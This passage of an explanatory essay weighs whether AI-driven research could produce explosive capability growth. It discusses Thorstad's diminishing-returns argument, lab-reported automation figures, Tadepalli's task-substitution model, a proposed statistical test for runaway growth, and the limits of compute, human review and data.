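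A fixed generation time would prevent ability from becoming infinite in a finite time, but ability could still grow explosively. With three months per generation and successive gains of 10-fold, 100-fold, 1,000-fold and 10,000-fold, ability would rise by a factor of 10¹⁰ in a year. Generation time limits growth more when the gains are modest. If each generation doubled ability and took six months to train and test, a thousandfold improvement would take five years.

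### Thorstad's case for diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) argues that advocates of an intelligence explosion have not justified the growth they assume. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years, continued between 1971 and 2014 only because companies greatly increased their research to offset an 18-fold fall in research productivity.

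These are good reasons to expect ideas to get harder to find, but they don't show that r, the number of times output doubles for each doubling of research effort, is below 1. By Thorstad's figures, chip capacity doubled 21 or 22 times while research effort doubled only about four times, so r was about 5. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, and factories had kept up, growth would have accelerated even as research productivity fell. Diminishing returns prevent an explosion only if they are steep enough to outweigh the growth in researchers, and we can't tell from the estimates for AI software whether they are.

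Thorstad's other main point is stronger. An explosion needs rapid growth to continue through many orders of magnitude, and growth often slows before then. A well-known 1960 model extrapolated the world's accelerating population growth to infinity by 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Similarly, an r of 1.2 measured from a decade of AI research may fall as the easy gains run out. The burden of proof is therefore still on anyone who predicts a thousandfold improvement. The prediction that AI will make research several times faster for a few years needs much less evidence, and some evidence for it now exists.

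### What the laboratories measure

That evidence comes mostly from the companies, which choose what to publish. In June 2026 Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its software. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic also said that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. In Anthropic's comparison, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than the company's staff 64% of the time, up from 50% for the models of 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share cannot exceed 100%, it must have been at most 1% at the start.

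These figures don't measure how fast AI itself is improving. More lines of code don't necessarily mean better models, and people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them. METR's 2026 survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below the fourfold gain Anthropic's engineers reported. A 2025 METR experiment found that AI slowed experienced programmers, though the models tested were much weaker.

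In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure. It divided its research on AI models into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had taken over each. By this measure Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February, although people still supervised the work. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, and Tadepalli points out that it published only totals, not the ratings for each task.

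Tadepalli's model gives a sense of what such a share could mean. If AI could do a fraction α of research tasks without help, and had unlimited computing power for them, research output could rise by at most a factor of

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where σ now measures how far one research task can replace another. With his value of 0.61 and α = 26%, the factor is about 2.2. It is 5.9 for 50% of tasks, 62 for 80% and 366 for 90%. The real gain today must be well below 2.2, because computing power is limited and Claude does not do the 26% by itself. But the last few tasks matter far more than the first ones, so a small effect now is compatible with a very large one later.

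### A statistical test for runaway growth

Anbar Jafari and colleagues propose a more direct test. They would record an AI system's capability over time, plot the logarithm of its growth against the logarithm of its level, and measure the slope, which is r in the growth equation. If r stays above 1 and no resource is running out, the data are consistent with growth that becomes infinite in a finite time.

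The test needs a lot of data. By their formula, detecting a slope of 1.2 takes about 39 independent measurements if growth varies by a typical factor of 1.6 around the trend and the level varies by a typical factor of 2.7. If the level varies half as much on a logarithmic scale, it takes about 155. Frontier models do not appear often enough to provide that many measurements in the few years that matter. Anbar Jafari and colleagues count a failure to find a slope above 1 as part of a certificate of safety, but with so little data, the test would often miss one.

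The result also depends on the scale. A score that rises by the same number of points every year has a slope of 0. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability by the exponential of such a score, which would have a slope of 1. Rescaling the individual scores generally changes the slope, although Anbar Jafari and colleagues claim that it does not. Measuring r requires a scale on which ability has a fixed relation to research output, and the economic models try to provide one.

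In this model, a cap on power can provably rule out runaway growth, but only if the gains from each unit of computing rise no faster than in proportion to ability. If they rise faster, runaway growth is possible on a fixed power supply, though the cap would still slow it.

### Which limits come first

On this evidence, computing power for experiments is probably the first limit a self-improving laboratory would meet. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, which keeps raising this limit, but that growth depends on factories, electricity and money, which software cannot produce quickly. Local opposition can also slow it, and led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

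The next limit is probably tasks that only people can do and results that only people can check. Chen and colleagues found few systems that improve themselves without human review. Data could also be a limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress has come from improving data, through better filtering and training exercises. Filtering may give only a one-time gain, but AI systems could help design new exercises.

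The theorems mainly limit individual components. A laboratory cannot speed up sorting by much, and it may be unable to compute exact attention in much less than quadratic time. It can work around both limits by working on other components or changing the design. No theorem yet sets a limit on AI research as a whole that is close to present performance.

The ranking depends heavily on σ, which the laboratories could measure better than outsiders can. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power, which would be expensive. A much cheaper first step is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers and the same chips, or with twice the chips and the same researchers.
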